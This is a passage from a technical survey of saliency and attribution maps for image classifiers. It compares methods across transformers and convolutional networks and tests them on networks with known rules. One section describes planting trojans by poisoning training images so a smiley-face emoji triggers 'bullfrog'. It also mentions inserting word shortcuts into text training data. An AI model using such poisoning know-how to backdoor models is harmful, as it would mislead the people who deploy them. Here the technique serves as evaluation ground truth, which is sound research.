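The average gradient map is therefore the gradient map of an ensemble that averages the copies' logits. The same is true of Integrated Gradients with a shared baseline. A hospital that used such an ensemble for diagnosis could show doctors the average map to explain the ensemble's output. Averaging does not produce the ensemble's map for Grad-CAM, whose ReLU removes negative scores before the averaging, or for maps of absolute values.

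The average map no longer explains any single copy, and it can hide disagreement. Suppose half the copies recognise a bird only by its beak and the other half only by its wings, with maps of (1, 0) and (0, 1). The average is (0.5, 0.5), the same as if every copy used both features equally. But the standard deviation for each feature is 0.5 when the copies disagree in this way and zero when they all use both features equally. Apicella and colleagues recommend publishing the standard deviation with the average map, or else reporting how often each feature is among a copy's top-scoring ones.

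Averaging also preserves whatever the copies have in common. If they all rely on a hospital's marker in an X-ray, the average map will show the marker more clearly. Averaging copies of one network also does not remove the influence of its architecture, which Woerl and colleagues would like to eliminate too. They did not try to average over architectures, because it is unclear which ones to include.

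## Do maps distinguish transformers from convolutional networks?

This question has two parts. The first is whether a transformer and a convolutional network get different maps for the same photograph. The second is whether attribution methods respond better to changes in the model or the image when the network is a transformer than when it is convolutional.

Saliency maps can distinguish architectures without responding to training, and vice versa. If a method drew a grid on every transformer's map and traced the photograph's edges on every convolutional network's map, anyone could tell the two architectures apart, but neither map would change as its network learned. A method that responded perfectly to training would give both networks the same map if both recognised a bird by its beak.

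### Do methods respond better on transformers?

Daroya and colleagues ran their benchmark on two convolutional networks, ResNet50 and ConvNeXt, and two transformers, ViT-B/16 and Swin-T. ViT-B/16 follows the original vision transformer design, with patches of 16 × 16 pixels. Swin computes attention within small windows and progressively merges patches. ConvNeXt has no attention but uses other design choices from transformers. The researchers fine-tuned each network on five datasets: CIFAR-10, Caltech 101 (everyday objects), CUB200 (birds), Oxford 102 (flowers) and EuroSAT (satellite images).

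They changed the model by using checkpoints saved during training, because they doubt that anyone can reliably predict how a map should respond to overwriting part of a network with random weights. They changed the image with ordinary alterations such as flips, rotations, blurring and contrast adjustments.

Their COSE score is the harmonic mean of C, the average SSIM between two maps when the prediction stays the same, and D, the average of 1 − SSIM when it changes:

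COSE = 2CD / (C + D)

Grad-CAM had the highest overall score of the seven methods, 64.66%. BlurIG, a version of Integrated Gradients whose path starts from a blurred image, came next with 63.23%, and Grad-CAM++, a variant of Grad-CAM that uses higher-order derivatives, came last with 54.59%. The choice of network affected scores at least as much as the choice of method. On CIFAR-10, Integrated Gradients scored 51.20% for ResNet50 and 66.68% for ViT-B/16. The table shows each method's average over the five datasets, in per cent. Guided IG is a version of Integrated Gradients that chooses its path to avoid noisy gradients.

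| Method | ResNet50 | ConvNeXt | Swin-T | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 58.5 | 63.8 | 66.6 | 68.7 |
| BlurIG | 60.7 | 59.3 | 65.6 | 66.0 |
| Integrated Gradients | 54.3 | 61.4 | 63.4 | 65.6 |
| LIME | 58.0 | 59.6 | 61.9 | 61.1 |
| SmoothGrad | 53.7 | 56.5 | 59.0 | 61.3 |
| Guided IG | 50.6 | 55.7 | 52.6 | 58.4 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 42.9 | 63.4 | 55.3 | 58.6 |

Daroya and colleagues conclude that most methods explain transformers better than convolutional networks. In their published scores, the two transformers average higher than the two convolutional networks in 34 of the 35 combinations of method and dataset.

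However, most of the gap comes from ResNet50. Averaged over all methods and datasets, ViT-B/16 scored 62.8%, Swin-T 60.6%, ConvNeXt 60.0% and ResNet50 54.1%. With Grad-CAM++, ConvNeXt scored higher than both transformers on every dataset, and the convolutional average was lower only because ResNet50 scored between 40% and 46%. BlurIG is the clearest exception, since both convolutional networks scored about five points below the transformers.

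The paper suggests that transformers get better maps because attention lets every patch use information from the whole image. This is hard to reconcile with ConvNeXt's scores, which almost matched Swin-T's even though ConvNeXt has no attention. Something else that ConvNeXt shares with transformers, such as the type of normalisation or the way it was trained, could explain the difference equally well.

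### What a COSE score can hide

A method can get a COSE score of up to 50% without responding to the prediction. If the average SSIM is s whether or not the prediction changes, then C = s and D = 1 − s, and the score is 2s(1 − s), which peaks at 50% when s = 0.5. The 51.20% for Integrated Gradients on ResNet50 is barely above this level. Even a higher score does not prove that a method responds to the prediction, because a stronger alteration changes both the prediction and the image more.

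Noise also raises D, because unrelated maps have an SSIM near zero. Pure noise still gets a low COSE score, but adding a moderate amount of noise to a method's maps can raise its score. For example, a method with C = 0.9 and D = 0.3 scores 45%. If added noise lowers every SSIM by a third, C falls to 0.6, D rises to 0.53 and the score rises to 56%, even though the maps now contain less information.

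This matters for comparing architectures, because the transformers had a higher D for almost every dataset and method, whereas the convolutional networks had a slightly higher C for Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++. Nishankar and colleagues found that ten of 11 methods, all but RISE, had a higher max-sensitivity on ViT-B/16 than on ResNet-50. Less stable maps may therefore account for some of the transformers' lead.

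Daroya and colleagues also compared each checkpoint's map with the map of the fully trained network. Only Grad-CAM and LIME maps clearly became more like the final map as accuracy rose. This trend is better evidence of model sensitivity than a high D, because noise would not produce it. The trend does not show that either method works better on transformers.

An earlier study, *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Patch Perturbations?* (2021), found that plain gradient maps differed between architectures. It placed an adversarial patch, a small area of pixels designed to mislead the network, in photographs. The gradient map of DeiT, a transformer similar to ViT-B/16, shifted towards the patch, while ResNet's hardly changed. If the patch changed ResNet's prediction, ResNet's map should have changed too. But the contrast may also reflect a real difference between the networks, since attention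 lets each image patch directly influence all the others.

### When a method does not fit the architecture

The August 2026 benchmark by Nishankar and colleagues covers 13 attribution methods and eight networks: ResNet-50 and seven vision transformers or hybrids. It measures map quality on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, not how the maps respond to training. A method that works well on one architecture and badly on another can make two networks look different even if they use the same parts of the image.

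One test checked whether the highest-scoring pixel was inside a box drawn around the object. The researchers ranked the methods on each network and compared the rankings. The average correlation between two networks' rankings was 0.35. It was only 0.17 between ResNet-50 and EfficientViT-B2, which replaces standard attention with a linear version that needs less computation.

These figures probably exaggerate how badly rankings transfer. The average box covered 59% of the image, which made the test easy, and eight of the 11 methods that work on ResNet-50 scored at least 0.92 on that model. When scores are this close, chance can easily change their order.

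A stricter test measured how much of a map's total score fell inside the object's exact outline. Across six methods, the published scores have a rank correlation of 0.82 between ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16, but −0.09 between ResNet-50 and EfficientViT-B2. Six methods are too few for a precise estimate, but the ranking of methods seems to transfer fairly well from ResNet-50 to ViT-B/16, the original kind of vision transformer, and not at all to EfficientViT-B2, which uses linear attention.

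Grad-CAM distinguishes the convolutional network ResNet-50 from the transformer EfficientViT-B2 mainly because it fails on EfficientViT-B2. It placed 58% of its total score inside the object for ResNet-50 but only 27% for EfficientViT-B2, where a random map would place about 18%. Someone who compared only these maps might conclude that EfficientViT-B2 relies on the background. VarGrad, which measures how much the gradient varies over noisy copies of the image, shows almost no difference between the networks, placing 58% inside the object for ResNet-50 and 57% for EfficientViT-B2.

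Grad-CAM++ has a different problem on ViT-B/16, where its maps are less stable than on ResNet-50. Its average max-sensitivity was 17.18 on ViT-B/16 and 0.19 on ResNet-50, but a few extreme images inflate the ViT-B/16 average. In a repeat with 100 images, the median was 2.03 on ViT-B/16 and 0.19 on ResNet-50, but one image reached 523. The typical map was therefore about ten times less stable on ViT-B/16, rather than the 90 times implied by the averages. For another 12 images, the method produced only a blank map.

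Nishankar and colleagues trace the instability to the weight that Grad-CAM++ gives each position in a feature map:

weight = a / (2a + b)

Here a is the second derivative of the logit with respect to the activation at that position, and b is the third derivative multiplied by the sum of the feature map. If a = 1 and b = −1.9, the weight is 10. If b moves slightly to −2.1, the weight becomes −10. Plain Grad-CAM averages the slopes, so it has no such division.

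They argue that global attention brings the denominator close to zero because every patch affects the logit through the same softmax. Their evidence is that Grad-CAM++ was stable on Swin-B, where attention is local. But they took Swin-B's feature map after its last attention layer and ViT-B/16's before its last one. Since there is no attention between Swin-B's feature map and its logits, the comparison can't show that local attention keeps the method stable, and the choice of layer may matter more.

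Software can have a large effect too. Plain Grad-CAM had an average max-sensitivity of 1.94 on ViT-B/16 with one library and 0.27 with the researchers' own code. The networks also range from about 9 million to 88 million weights, and Nishankar and colleagues note that they cannot separate the effects of architecture and size.

### Testing one network on another's map

Looking at two maps side by side does not show whether the difference matters to either network. Jiang, Khorram and Li (2022), in *Comparing the Decision-Making Mechanisms by Transformers and CNNs via Explanation Methods*, tested this by showing one network the regions that mattered to another. They call the procedure cross-testing:

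1. Make a map for network A with iGOS++, a method that searches for a small set of regions that is enough for A to recognise the image.
2. Start from a blurred photograph and reveal the sharp pixels in order of their scores.
3. Record the probability that network B gives the correct class at each stage, and average it.
4. Rescale the result so that 0 corresponds to the fully blurred photograph and 1 to the original.

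The table gives the results for four networks of similar size and accuracy. DeiT-S is a small DeiT.

| Map made for | Tested on ResNet50 | Tested on ConvNeXt-T | Tested on Swin-T | Tested on DeiT-S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 0.926 | 0.821 | 0.818 | 0.854 |
| ConvNeXt-T | 0.719 | 0.947 | 0.749 | 0.789 |
| Swin-T | 0.767 | 0.796 | 0.943 | 0.848 |
| DeiT-S | 0.758 | 0.783 | 0.788 | 1.008 |

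Every network did best with its own map. DeiT-S scored above 1 because it was sometimes more confident with part of the image blurred. But iGOS++ selects regions that raise the network's confidence, which is also what the test measures, so a network's own map has some built-in advantage.

ResNet50's maps worked fairly well for the other three networks, but those networks' maps worked less well for ResNet50. Jiang and colleagues take this to mean that older convolutional networks use fewer features, and that newer networks mostly use those features too. Alternatively, iGOS++ may simply find more useful regions on ResNet50.

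The table only partly separates transformers from convolutional networks. Swin-T did better with ResNet50's maps (0.818) than with those of DeiT-S, another transformer (0.788). When Jiang and colleagues plotted all 19 networks by the similarity of their scores, networks of the same type formed clusters, but ConvNeXt and its variants formed a cluster of their own.

A fair comparison also needs copies of each model retrained with different seeds. In cross-tests between such copies, the average score was 0.869 for Swin-T and 0.926 for DeiT-S. Replacing Swin-T's own maps with those of its copies lowered the score by 0.074, and replacing them with ResNet50's maps lowered it by 0.125. Retraining accounts for about 60% of the larger drop, close to the share in the X-ray comparison of two convolutional networks.

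The true share could be higher. Three copies give nine combinations of map and network, and in three of these a copy is tested on its own map. The paper doesn't say whether the average includes those three. If it does, Swin-T's score with another copy's maps is about 0.83, hardly better than its score with ResNet50's maps.

Jiang and colleagues repeated the cross-tests with Score-CAM, which weights each feature map by how the output responds when only the region it highlights is visible. ConvNeXt-T scored 0.632 with its own maps and 0.752 with those of VGG19, an older convolutional network. DeiT-S scored 0.664 with its own maps and 0.758 with VGG19's. VGG19's maps thus identified the regions each network relied on better than the network's own maps did, so some of the difference between Score-CAM maps must come from how well the method works on each network.

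### Attention or normalisation?

In another experiment, Jiang and colleagues looked for differences that a single map cannot show. They divided each photograph into a 7 × 7 grid and searched for minimal sets of patches that kept the network's probability at 90% or more of its original value when everything else was blurred. They then removed patches from each set and counted how many of the smaller sets kept at least 50% of the original value. A high count means the network's confidence falls gradually as evidence disappears.

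The average count per photograph was 297 for ResNet50, 2,408 for DeiT-S and 7,268 for Swin-T. Variation between training runs is too small to explain this gap. Three copies of Swin-T averaged 6,349 with a standard deviation of 488, while three copies of a ResNet50 trained with a newer recipe averaged 214 with a standard deviation of 68.

But ConvNeXt-T, a convolutional network, had a count of 5,360, so the gap does not separate transformers from convolutional networks. To find out why, the researchers changed one design choice at a time. ConvNeXt and Swin use layer normalisation, which rescales values across all the channels of a layer, while ResNet50 uses batch normalisation, which rescales each channel separately.

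| Network | Layer normalisation | Batch normalisation |
|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-T with smaller filters | 3,090 | 673 |
| Swin-T with smaller windows | 4,276 | 943 |

Switching to batch normalisation lowered the count by 78% in both networks but lowered ImageNet accuracy by only half a percentage point. Shrinking the filters or windows lowered the count by about 40%. Jiang and colleagues suggest that with batch normalisation a few channels can dominate the prediction, so the network's confidence drops quickly when their evidence disappears.

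Training can have a similar effect. Distillation, in which DeiT-S also learned to imitate a convolutional network, reduced its count from 2,408 to 468. The distilled model was still a transformer, but by this measure it behaved much more like ResNet50.

The size of the gap depends on what replaces the removed patches. When grey was used instead of blur, the count fell to 1,374 for Swin-T and 234 for ResNet50, and the ratio between them fell from about 24 to 6. Very large counts tend to come from photographs that need many patches, because each extra patch doubles the number of possible subsets.

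### Equal predictions from different kinds of model

None of these comparisons required the networks to make the same prediction for each image. Thackshanaramana compared only cases where the models' predictions agreed, but the models were trees, linear models and small neural networks rather than transformers. The table shows the average rank correlation between two models' SHAP scores and how often that correlation was below 0.5.

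| Pair of models | Average correlation | Below 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Two linear models | 0.827 | 6.7% |
| Two tree-based models | 0.717 | 10.0% |
| Two neural networks | 0.552 | 34.4% |
| Linear and tree-based | 0.525 | 40.1% |
| Neural network and tree-based | 0.509 | 48.8% |
| Neural network and linear | 0.509 | 46.9% |

The kind of model clearly affects explanations for trees and linear models. It matters little for neural networks, because explanations from two neural networks already differ almost as much as those from a neural network and a tree. Thackshanaramana attributes the differences between neural networks to random choices in training and acknowledges that they complicate the paper's main claim.

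The paper also reports a controlled experiment with identical training data. Two copies of XGBoost, a tree-based model, trained with different seeds had a correlation of 1.000, while XGBoost and logistic regression had a correlation of 0.369. Thackshanaramana concludes that the kind of model causes the entire gap. But XGBoost makes no random choices with its default settings, so the two copies were probably the same model. The experiment therefore provides very little evidence about how much retraining matters.

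These results give no reason to expect a similar gap between transformers and convolutional networks. The paper's argument about combinations of features distinguishes trees from linear models, but transformers and convolutional networks can both represent such combinations. Thackshanaramana leaves the case of transformers open.

### How much of the difference is the patch grid?

Gradient maps of vision transformers often show a grid of squares. Bacha and George (2025), in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, saw this grid when they compared ViT-B/16 with ResNet-18 and ResNet-50. Their maps mark the parts of a training image that influenced a later prediction, but their method uses gradients in much the same way as ordinary saliency maps do. Bacha and George attribute the squares to the step that turns each 16 × 16 patch into a token.

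The chain rule shows why. Let p be a patch, r a pixel's position within it, and t_d(p) the d-th number in the patch's token. The gradient at that pixel is:

∂S/∂x(p, r) = Σ_d E_d(r) × ∂S/∂t_d(p)

E_d(r) is the weight that connects position r to the d-th number, and it is the same for every patch. Suppose each patch has two pixels and each token has two numbers, with weights E₁ = (1, −1) and E₂ = (1, 1). If the slopes for one token are (2, 1), its pixels get the scores (3, −1). If the slopes for the next token are ten times smaller, its pixels get (0.3, −0.1). The pattern repeats, and the brightness jumps at the border between the patches. Real tokens contain hundreds of numbers, so the pattern can vary from patch to patch, but the scores still don't have to change smoothly across the border.

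*DAVE* (2026) shows these artefacts in several transformers with 16 × 16 patches, most noticeably in SmoothGrad maps, and proposes a method for reducing them. SmoothGrad's averaging does not remove them because the patch borders are in the same place in every noisy copy.

Convolutional networks can leave a grid too, though a finer one. Many of their layers have a stride of 2, so the filter moves two pixels at a time. *Smooth Deep Saliency* (2024) gives the example of a 2 × 2 filter with weights 1, 1, 1 and −1. With a stride of 2, each pixel falls under exactly one weight. If the outputs are added up, one pixel in each 2 × 2 block gets a gradient of −1 and the other three get 1, whatever the image shows.

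Grad-CAM maps have coarser blocks. Swin-B and two other transformers that Nishankar and colleagues tested end in a 7 × 7 feature map, which the software enlarges 32 times in each dimension. ResNet-50 also ends in a 7 × 7 feature map for images of this size, so these blocks are not a sign of a transformer. ViT-B/16 keeps a 14 × 14 grid, so its Grad-CAM maps can show smaller details than ResNet-50's even if both networks use the same parts of the image.

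A simple classifier could probably use these patterns to tell a ViT-B/16 gradient map from a ResNet-50 one almost every time, so separability would be close to 1. It could do the same for untrained networks, because the grid comes from the architecture, so high separability between architectures is weak evidence that the networks learned different things.

An experimenter could reduce the effect of the grid by averaging both networks' maps, and those of retrained copies of each network, over the same 16 × 16 blocks before comparing them. If the maps of the two architectures still differed more than those of the copies, the fine pattern within patches could not be the reason. Jiang and colleagues' cross-tests come close to this, because iGOS++ made every network's map on the same 28 × 28 grid. In those tests, Swin-T's scores with its copies' maps differed from its scores with ResNet50's maps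 by 0.05, about the same as the standard deviation of the scores between copies.

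## Does a difference between maps show that the models rely on different things?

A neural network can learn to recognise which classifier a saliency map came from. *Saliency Maps Contain Network "Fingerprints"* (2022), a workshop paper, shows this by computing maps from several "primary" networks and training a "secondary" network to identify the source of each map. This worked for several attribution methods and for both plain convolutional networks and ResNets as primary networks. Some methods shared a fingerprint, while others had their own.

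This proves that the maps carry information about the model. An edge detector would produce the same map of a photograph for every primary network, so the secondary network would have to guess which one the map came from. But a map can identify a network without showing what the network relies on. The secondary network may use patterns too faint for a person to notice, as a simple classifier can when it separates the maps of retrained copies. Those patterns may also be unrelated to which parts of the photograph matter to each network. To test whether maps show what a model relies on, researchers need models for which they already know the answer.

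### Networks that follow a known rule

Kim, Plumb and Talwalkar (2022), in *Sanity Simulations for Saliency Methods*, obtained such models by controlling the training data. Each image is a black 64 × 64 pixel square with up to three white objects in random places: a letter (A or B), a large box and a small box. A rule sets the label, such as 1 if both boxes are present and 0 otherwise, whatever the letter. They trained a small convolutional network on many combinations of objects, then tested it on new images of each combination. They compared images that differed in only one object, which let them confirm which objects affected the prediction.

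There were seven rules. Two were simple and depended on one object, either the large box or the letter. The other five involved several objects, and four of these were conditional. Under one conditional rule, the label depends on whether the large box is present if the small box is present, and on the letter if the small box is absent.

Kim and colleagues scored each map by the share of its attribution that fell on the relevant objects, and counted a share above 0.5 as a success. With the simple rules, most methods succeeded on average, but the gradient, SmoothGrad, DeconvNet and Guided Backpropagation did not. Adding an irrelevant object drew some of the attribution away from the relevant one, even though the network still ignored the added object. With the complex rules, only one version of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) succeeded on every combination of relevant and irrelevant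 objects, and only for the rule about both boxes.

The black background probably helped the methods that multiply by the input, because if black is encoded as zero, all their attribution has to fall on the objects. When the researchers replaced the black with photographs of baseball stadiums, every method's worst-case score was far below 0.5, even for the simple rules. But 0.5 is a demanding threshold for methods that don't multiply by the input. The large box covers only 2.4% of the image, so a map with 30% of its attribution there would fail, even though that is about 12 times the share expected by chance.

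Integrated Gradients, one of the best methods in the study, highlighted nearly every object under every rule. In one image, the large box looked like the most important object even for the network that used only the letter. Someone who didn't know the rules could not have worked out from these maps which rule each network followed.

Some rules are impossible to tell apart from one map, even if the method works exactly as intended. Let x₁ and x₂ be 1 if the corresponding box is present and 0 if not, and consider a model that requires both boxes and another that requires at least one:

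both(x) = x₁·x₂

either(x) = x₁ + x₂ − x₁·x₂

For an image with both boxes, each model outputs 1. With a baseline of (0, 0), Integrated Gradients and SHAP give the map (½, ½) for both models. But removing one box drops the first model's output to 0 and leaves the second's at 1. The plain gradient gives different maps for the two models, (1, 1) and (0, 0), but a user could take the zeros to mean that the second model ignores both boxes.

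A different image reveals the difference between these two models. If only the first box is present, Integrated Gradients gives (0, 0) for the first model and (1, 0) for the second. Two models with the same map for one image may therefore still use its contents differently, and finding out requires maps for several well-chosen images.

A newer benchmark, *XAI-Units* (2025), specifies each model by a formula instead of relying on training to produce the intended behaviour, and derives the correct scores from that formula. These scores are only as meaningful as the baseline they are measured against. In *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?*, Chaszczewicz (2023) also warns that results on data with known answers may not carry over to real data.

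### Networks with a planted trigger

Another way to know what a network relies on is to plant a fault in it. Casper, Li and colleagues did this in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (2023) with trojans, which are hidden associations between a trigger and a wrong answer. They pasted a small patch into one in every 3,000 ImageNet training photographs, changed the labels of those photographs, and trained an existing network on them for two more rounds. Afterwards, a smiley-face emoji anywhere in a photograph made a ResNet50 predict "bullfrog" 95.8% of the time. A map that explains this prediction should highlight the emoji.

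The researchers tested 16 attribution methods on a ResNet50 and a VGG19, using 100 photographs with triggers. They computed the Pearson correlation between each map and a mask that was 1 on the patch and 0 elsewhere, and did the same for an edge detector, which does not use the network. Only occlusion consistently beat the edge detector, though the gradient, LIME and three other methods did slightly better than it on average.

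The measure may favour occlusion, because it gives higher scores to maps that fill the whole patch. The patch was 64 pixels wide and the image 224, so the patch covered about 8% of the area. If a map highlighted a tenth of the patch's pixels equally and nothing else, its correlation with the mask would be only 0.30, although a user would find the trigger immediately. Occlusion covers whole blocks of the image at a time, so its maps look more like the mask. Casper and colleagues note that occlusion is known to have difficulty with very small features, very large ones and sets of features.

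In other ways the task was easier than real debugging, because networks learn trojans unusually strongly and the test photographs already contained the trigger. Without such photographs, an engineer would get no hint of the trojan from any map.

*A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) also uses planted triggers as the correct answer. Sarpong and Commey describe a version of this approach for text, in which researchers insert known word shortcuts into the training data, check that the trained model uses them, and then see whether the attribution method ranks those words near the top.

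A high score on such a test can still mislead unless the experimenter also makes maps for a network without the trojan. A bright yellow emoji stands out in most photographs, so a method might highlight it for any network.

### One watermark, three kinds of training

Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, ran an experiment with this kind of control. They trained convolutional networks to tell cats from dogs, using 4,800 photographs of each, and varied how often a translucent watermark appeared on each animal. In the first group of networks' training data, the watermark was on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats. In the second group's, it was on half of each, and in the third group's there was no watermark. Each group had 25 networks, from five data splits and five random initialisations.

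The first group learned the shortcut. Its AUROC, the probability that a network ranks a random dog above a random cat, was 0.92 on test images with the same uneven split of watermarks between cats and dogs. It fell to 0.79 when the watermark was equally common on both. The second group scored 0.89 on both sets of images.

Clark and colleagues then made maps of test photographs with and without the watermark and divided the average score in the watermarked area by the average over the whole image. They used Integrated Gradients, DeconvNet, a gradient-based version of SHAP and two versions of LRP. The presence of the watermark explained more than 45% of the variation in this ratio, while whether the watermark had been linked to the class during training explained at most 3%. The maps resembled the output of an edge detector, and the watermark's score dropped substantially when they encoded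 bright pixels as small numbers instead of large ones.

An engineer who suspected a shortcut because a map highlighted the watermark would be right about the first group but wrong about the second. This casts doubt on earlier successes, such as a well-known case in which LRP highlighted a photographer's watermark on pictures of horses. That network may well have used the watermark, but the map alone is weak evidence that it did.

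The results do not fully show that the maps were wrong, because a feature can affect a network's output without being informative about the class. The third group was trained without watermarks, yet its AUROC fell from 0.90 on clean images to 0.85 on images with uneven watermarks. The watermark therefore influenced these networks, and some attribution to it was correct. Even the second group may have used the watermarked pixels to work out what was underneath. The researchers also took absolute values, which removed the signs. In the first group, the watermark should have counted consistently towards "dog", and signed maps might have shown this. The researchers did not test Grad-CAM or occlusion.

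Photographs without the planted feature are a useful test because the method has nothing to outline in them. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), a textbook, trains a network to associate a white square in the corner with the class "automobile". The network was 98.0% accurate on images with the square and 63.0% accurate on images without it. The highest score fell on the corner in 96% of gradient maps and 100% of Grad-CAM maps when the square was present, and in 56% and 92% when it was absent.

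A map that highlights an empty corner can be correct, because the absence of the square also affects this network's prediction. According to the textbook, Grad-CAM is the more trustworthy detector here. Comparison with a network trained without the shortcut is still essential, because the way convolutional networks treat image borders could also produce high scores in a corner.

Combining maps can reveal shortcuts that are hard to spot in single images. *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) divides each image into segments, such as individual objects, and records each segment's average saliency in a table. The tables revealed shortcuts even when they appeared in only a small fraction of the images. However, the method depends on the segmentation, because the table doesn't list a shortcut separately if it shares a segment with something else.

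### Do maps change for the same reasons as predictions?

Karimi, Muandet and colleagues (2023), in *On the Relationship Between Explanation and Prediction*, studied differences that are more ordinary and less clear-cut than planted features. They used an existing collection of 30,000 small convolutional networks. The networks all had the same seed and the same architecture, with three layers and 4,970 weights, but differed in training settings such as the optimiser, the activation function and the type of initialisation, which the collection's creators had chosen at random.

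Random choice makes the settings comparable to treatments in a medical trial. If nothing else determines which networks get a particular optimiser, then a systematic difference between those networks and the others is an effect of the optimiser. For each image, the researchers measured how much a setting changed the prediction and how much it changed the map. Their measure of the difference between two predictions, or two maps, a and b is:

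2 − 2 × exp(−γ × ‖a − b‖²)

It is 0 if a and b are identical and approaches 2 as they move apart, and γ sets how quickly. The researchers then correlated the effects on predictions with the effects on maps. As a reference, they used an imaginary method whose "map" is the prediction itself, which gives a correlation of 1.

For the gradient and Integrated Gradients, the correlation was generally higher in more accurate networks, but it was never more than moderate and fell in the most accurate 1%. Grad-CAM did worse, even though it had passed Adebayo and colleagues' randomisation test.

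Karimi and colleagues also tried to separate a setting's indirect effect on a map, which goes through the prediction, from its direct effect, which covers everything else. To weaken the indirect effect, they shuffled the predictions, recomputed the maps for the shuffled predictions, and looked at how much of the correlation remained. For SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM, most of the influence was direct. The gap between the real methods and the reference grew as networks became more accurate. The researchers find this worrying because accurate networks are the ones people are likely to use.

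But a good map should reflect how the model reaches its prediction, not only the prediction itself. The two linear models with weights (3, −1) and (1, 2) make the same prediction at the input (3, 2) for different reasons, so a useful method gives them different maps. This analysis would count that difference as direct influence, which would make it look like a fault. The settings affect the map through the network's learned weights, so the direct influence includes both real differences in what networks rely on and artefacts of the method.

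Using the same seed also doesn't remove the randomness of training. Switching optimisers is a far bigger change than the tiny change to one starting weight that Summers and Dinneen tested. The measured effect of a new optimiser on a single pair of networks therefore includes the kind of variation that separates retrained copies. Averaging over many networks reduces this problem but doesn't help someone with only two networks to compare.

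The study therefore shows that predictions and maps often change by different amounts, but not how many of the changes in the maps are justified.

### What a score can fail to reveal

A mathematical result limits what some maps can reveal, however carefully one compares them. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) consider a user who wants to know how a model's output would change if one feature changed by up to δ. Their theorem applies to attribution methods that satisfy completeness (the scores sum to the change in output from the baseline) and linearity, as Integrated Gradients and SHAP do. Linearity means that when a model adds up separate functions, one per feature, each feature gets the score its own function would get alone.

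The theorem also makes two assumptions. First, the baseline must include feature values outside the range the user is asking about, as a black image usually does. Second, the class of possible models must include functions that behave in any chosen way inside that range and are piecewise linear outside it. ReLU networks of moderate size can represent such functions if the chosen behaviour is also piecewise linear.

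Under these conditions, any behaviour inside the range is compatible with any score. For example, suppose a model f has one input, and we are explaining its output at x = 2, which is 1, against a baseline of x = 0. The range of interest is 1.9 to 2.1, and straight lines connect this part of the function to the rest. Completeness fixes the score at f(2) − f(0).

| Behaviour between 1.9 and 2.1 | Score if f(0) = 0 | Score if f(0) = 1 |
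|---|---|---|
| Flat: f(x) = 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Steep: f(x) = 1 + 5(x − 2) | 1 | 0 |

A score of 1 can belong to a flat function or a steep one, and so can a score of 0. With more features, the proof uses a model that depends only on the feature in question, so the same argument applies. Any rule for deciding between "flat" and "steep" from the score alone must satisfy:

(worst-case rate of correct "flat" answers) + (worst-case rate of correct "steep" answers) ≤ 1

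Tossing a coin gives a score of exactly 1, because it is right half the time in each case. The score is therefore no better than guessing if the user knows nothing else about the model.

The table shows that two models can behave differently near the input and get equal scores, or behave identically there and get different scores. Integrated Gradients satisfies implementation invariance, so if it gives two networks different maps, with the same baseline and an exact integral, the networks must compute different functions. But the functions may differ near the black image at the start of the path, rather than near the photograph at the end, which is what the user wanted to know about.

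The theorem doesn't apply to the gradient because the gradient is not complete. In the table, it is 0 for both flat functions and 5 for both steep ones. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that it always correctly indicates whether the output responds to sufficiently small changes. How small the changes must be depends on the model, and the guarantee doesn't cover larger changes, such as removing a watermark.

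The theorem covers the worst case, so Integrated Gradients and SHAP could still work well on the networks that training actually produces. To check, the researchers trained ten networks with different seeds on each of eight datasets. They used each method to predict whether raising a feature would raise the output, and whether the output was unusually responsive to the feature. Integrated Gradients and SHAP were close to guessing in almost every experiment. The gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some of the five tabular datasets, but no method was clearly better than guessing on the three image datasets.

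In the image experiments, each feature was a single pixel, and the researchers changed its value by up to 10% of its range. Users usually care about regions, such as a bird's beak, and a map could be wrong about most individual pixels but right about the beak. The theorem also covers groups of features, so maps are not guaranteed to be right about regions either, but the experiments do not show how often maps get regions wrong.

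### Restricting the models or asking them directly

*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) shows that whether an explanation is informative depends on what the user already knows about the model. It calls an explanation informative if it rules out some ways the model could label other inputs that the prediction alone does not rule out. Gradients are uninformative if the model could be any differentiable function, but become informative if its slopes and curvature are known to be small enough. SHAP is uninformative if the model could be any decision tree, but becomes informative if the tree is known to be shallow enough.

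A limit on curvature turns a difference between gradient maps into evidence about behaviour. Suppose the slope of each of two functions can change by at most 2 for every unit of x. If the slope is 5 at some point, then an increase of 0.1 in x raises the output by:

5 × 0.1 ± ½ × 2 × 0.1² = 0.5 ± 0.01

If the other function has a slope of 0 there, its output changes by at most 0.01, so the two models must respond differently to this change. Without the limit on how fast the slope can change, the slopes of 5 and 0 could come from tiny ripples, as in the earlier example of x + 0.01 × sin(1000x), whose slope can change at a rate of up to 10,000 per unit.

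Limiting only the steepness of the functions does not solve the problem with Integrated Gradients and SHAP. None of the functions in the table needs a slope above 5, and the scores still don't distinguish flat from steep. It is also unclear how far the positive results apply to image classifiers. Günther and colleagues prove them for tabular data, and ordinary image networks have no useful guarantee about their curvature. The literature they review also shows that networks with nearly equal predictions can be built to have very different maps.

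The other way around the theorem is to query the model directly, for example by changing a watermark to see whether it affects the output. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that random queries will eventually find any effect above a chosen size, provided there is a known limit on how steeply the model's output can change. However, testing every possible pattern of changes takes many model evaluations. For ten pixels that can each change by 5%, they estimate that a 90% chance of finding an effect of more than 1% on the output requires about 20,000 evaluations, and this number grows exponentially with the number of pixels.

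Answering a specific question takes far fewer evaluations. To check whether two networks rely on a watermark, an engineer can add it to 100 photographs, run both networks on each photograph with and without it, and compare how much their outputs change. This takes 400 evaluations. Kim and colleagues used the same kind of comparison to verify their networks' rules before computing any maps. However, the engineer has to suspect the watermark first, and the result applies only to the alteration and photographs tested.
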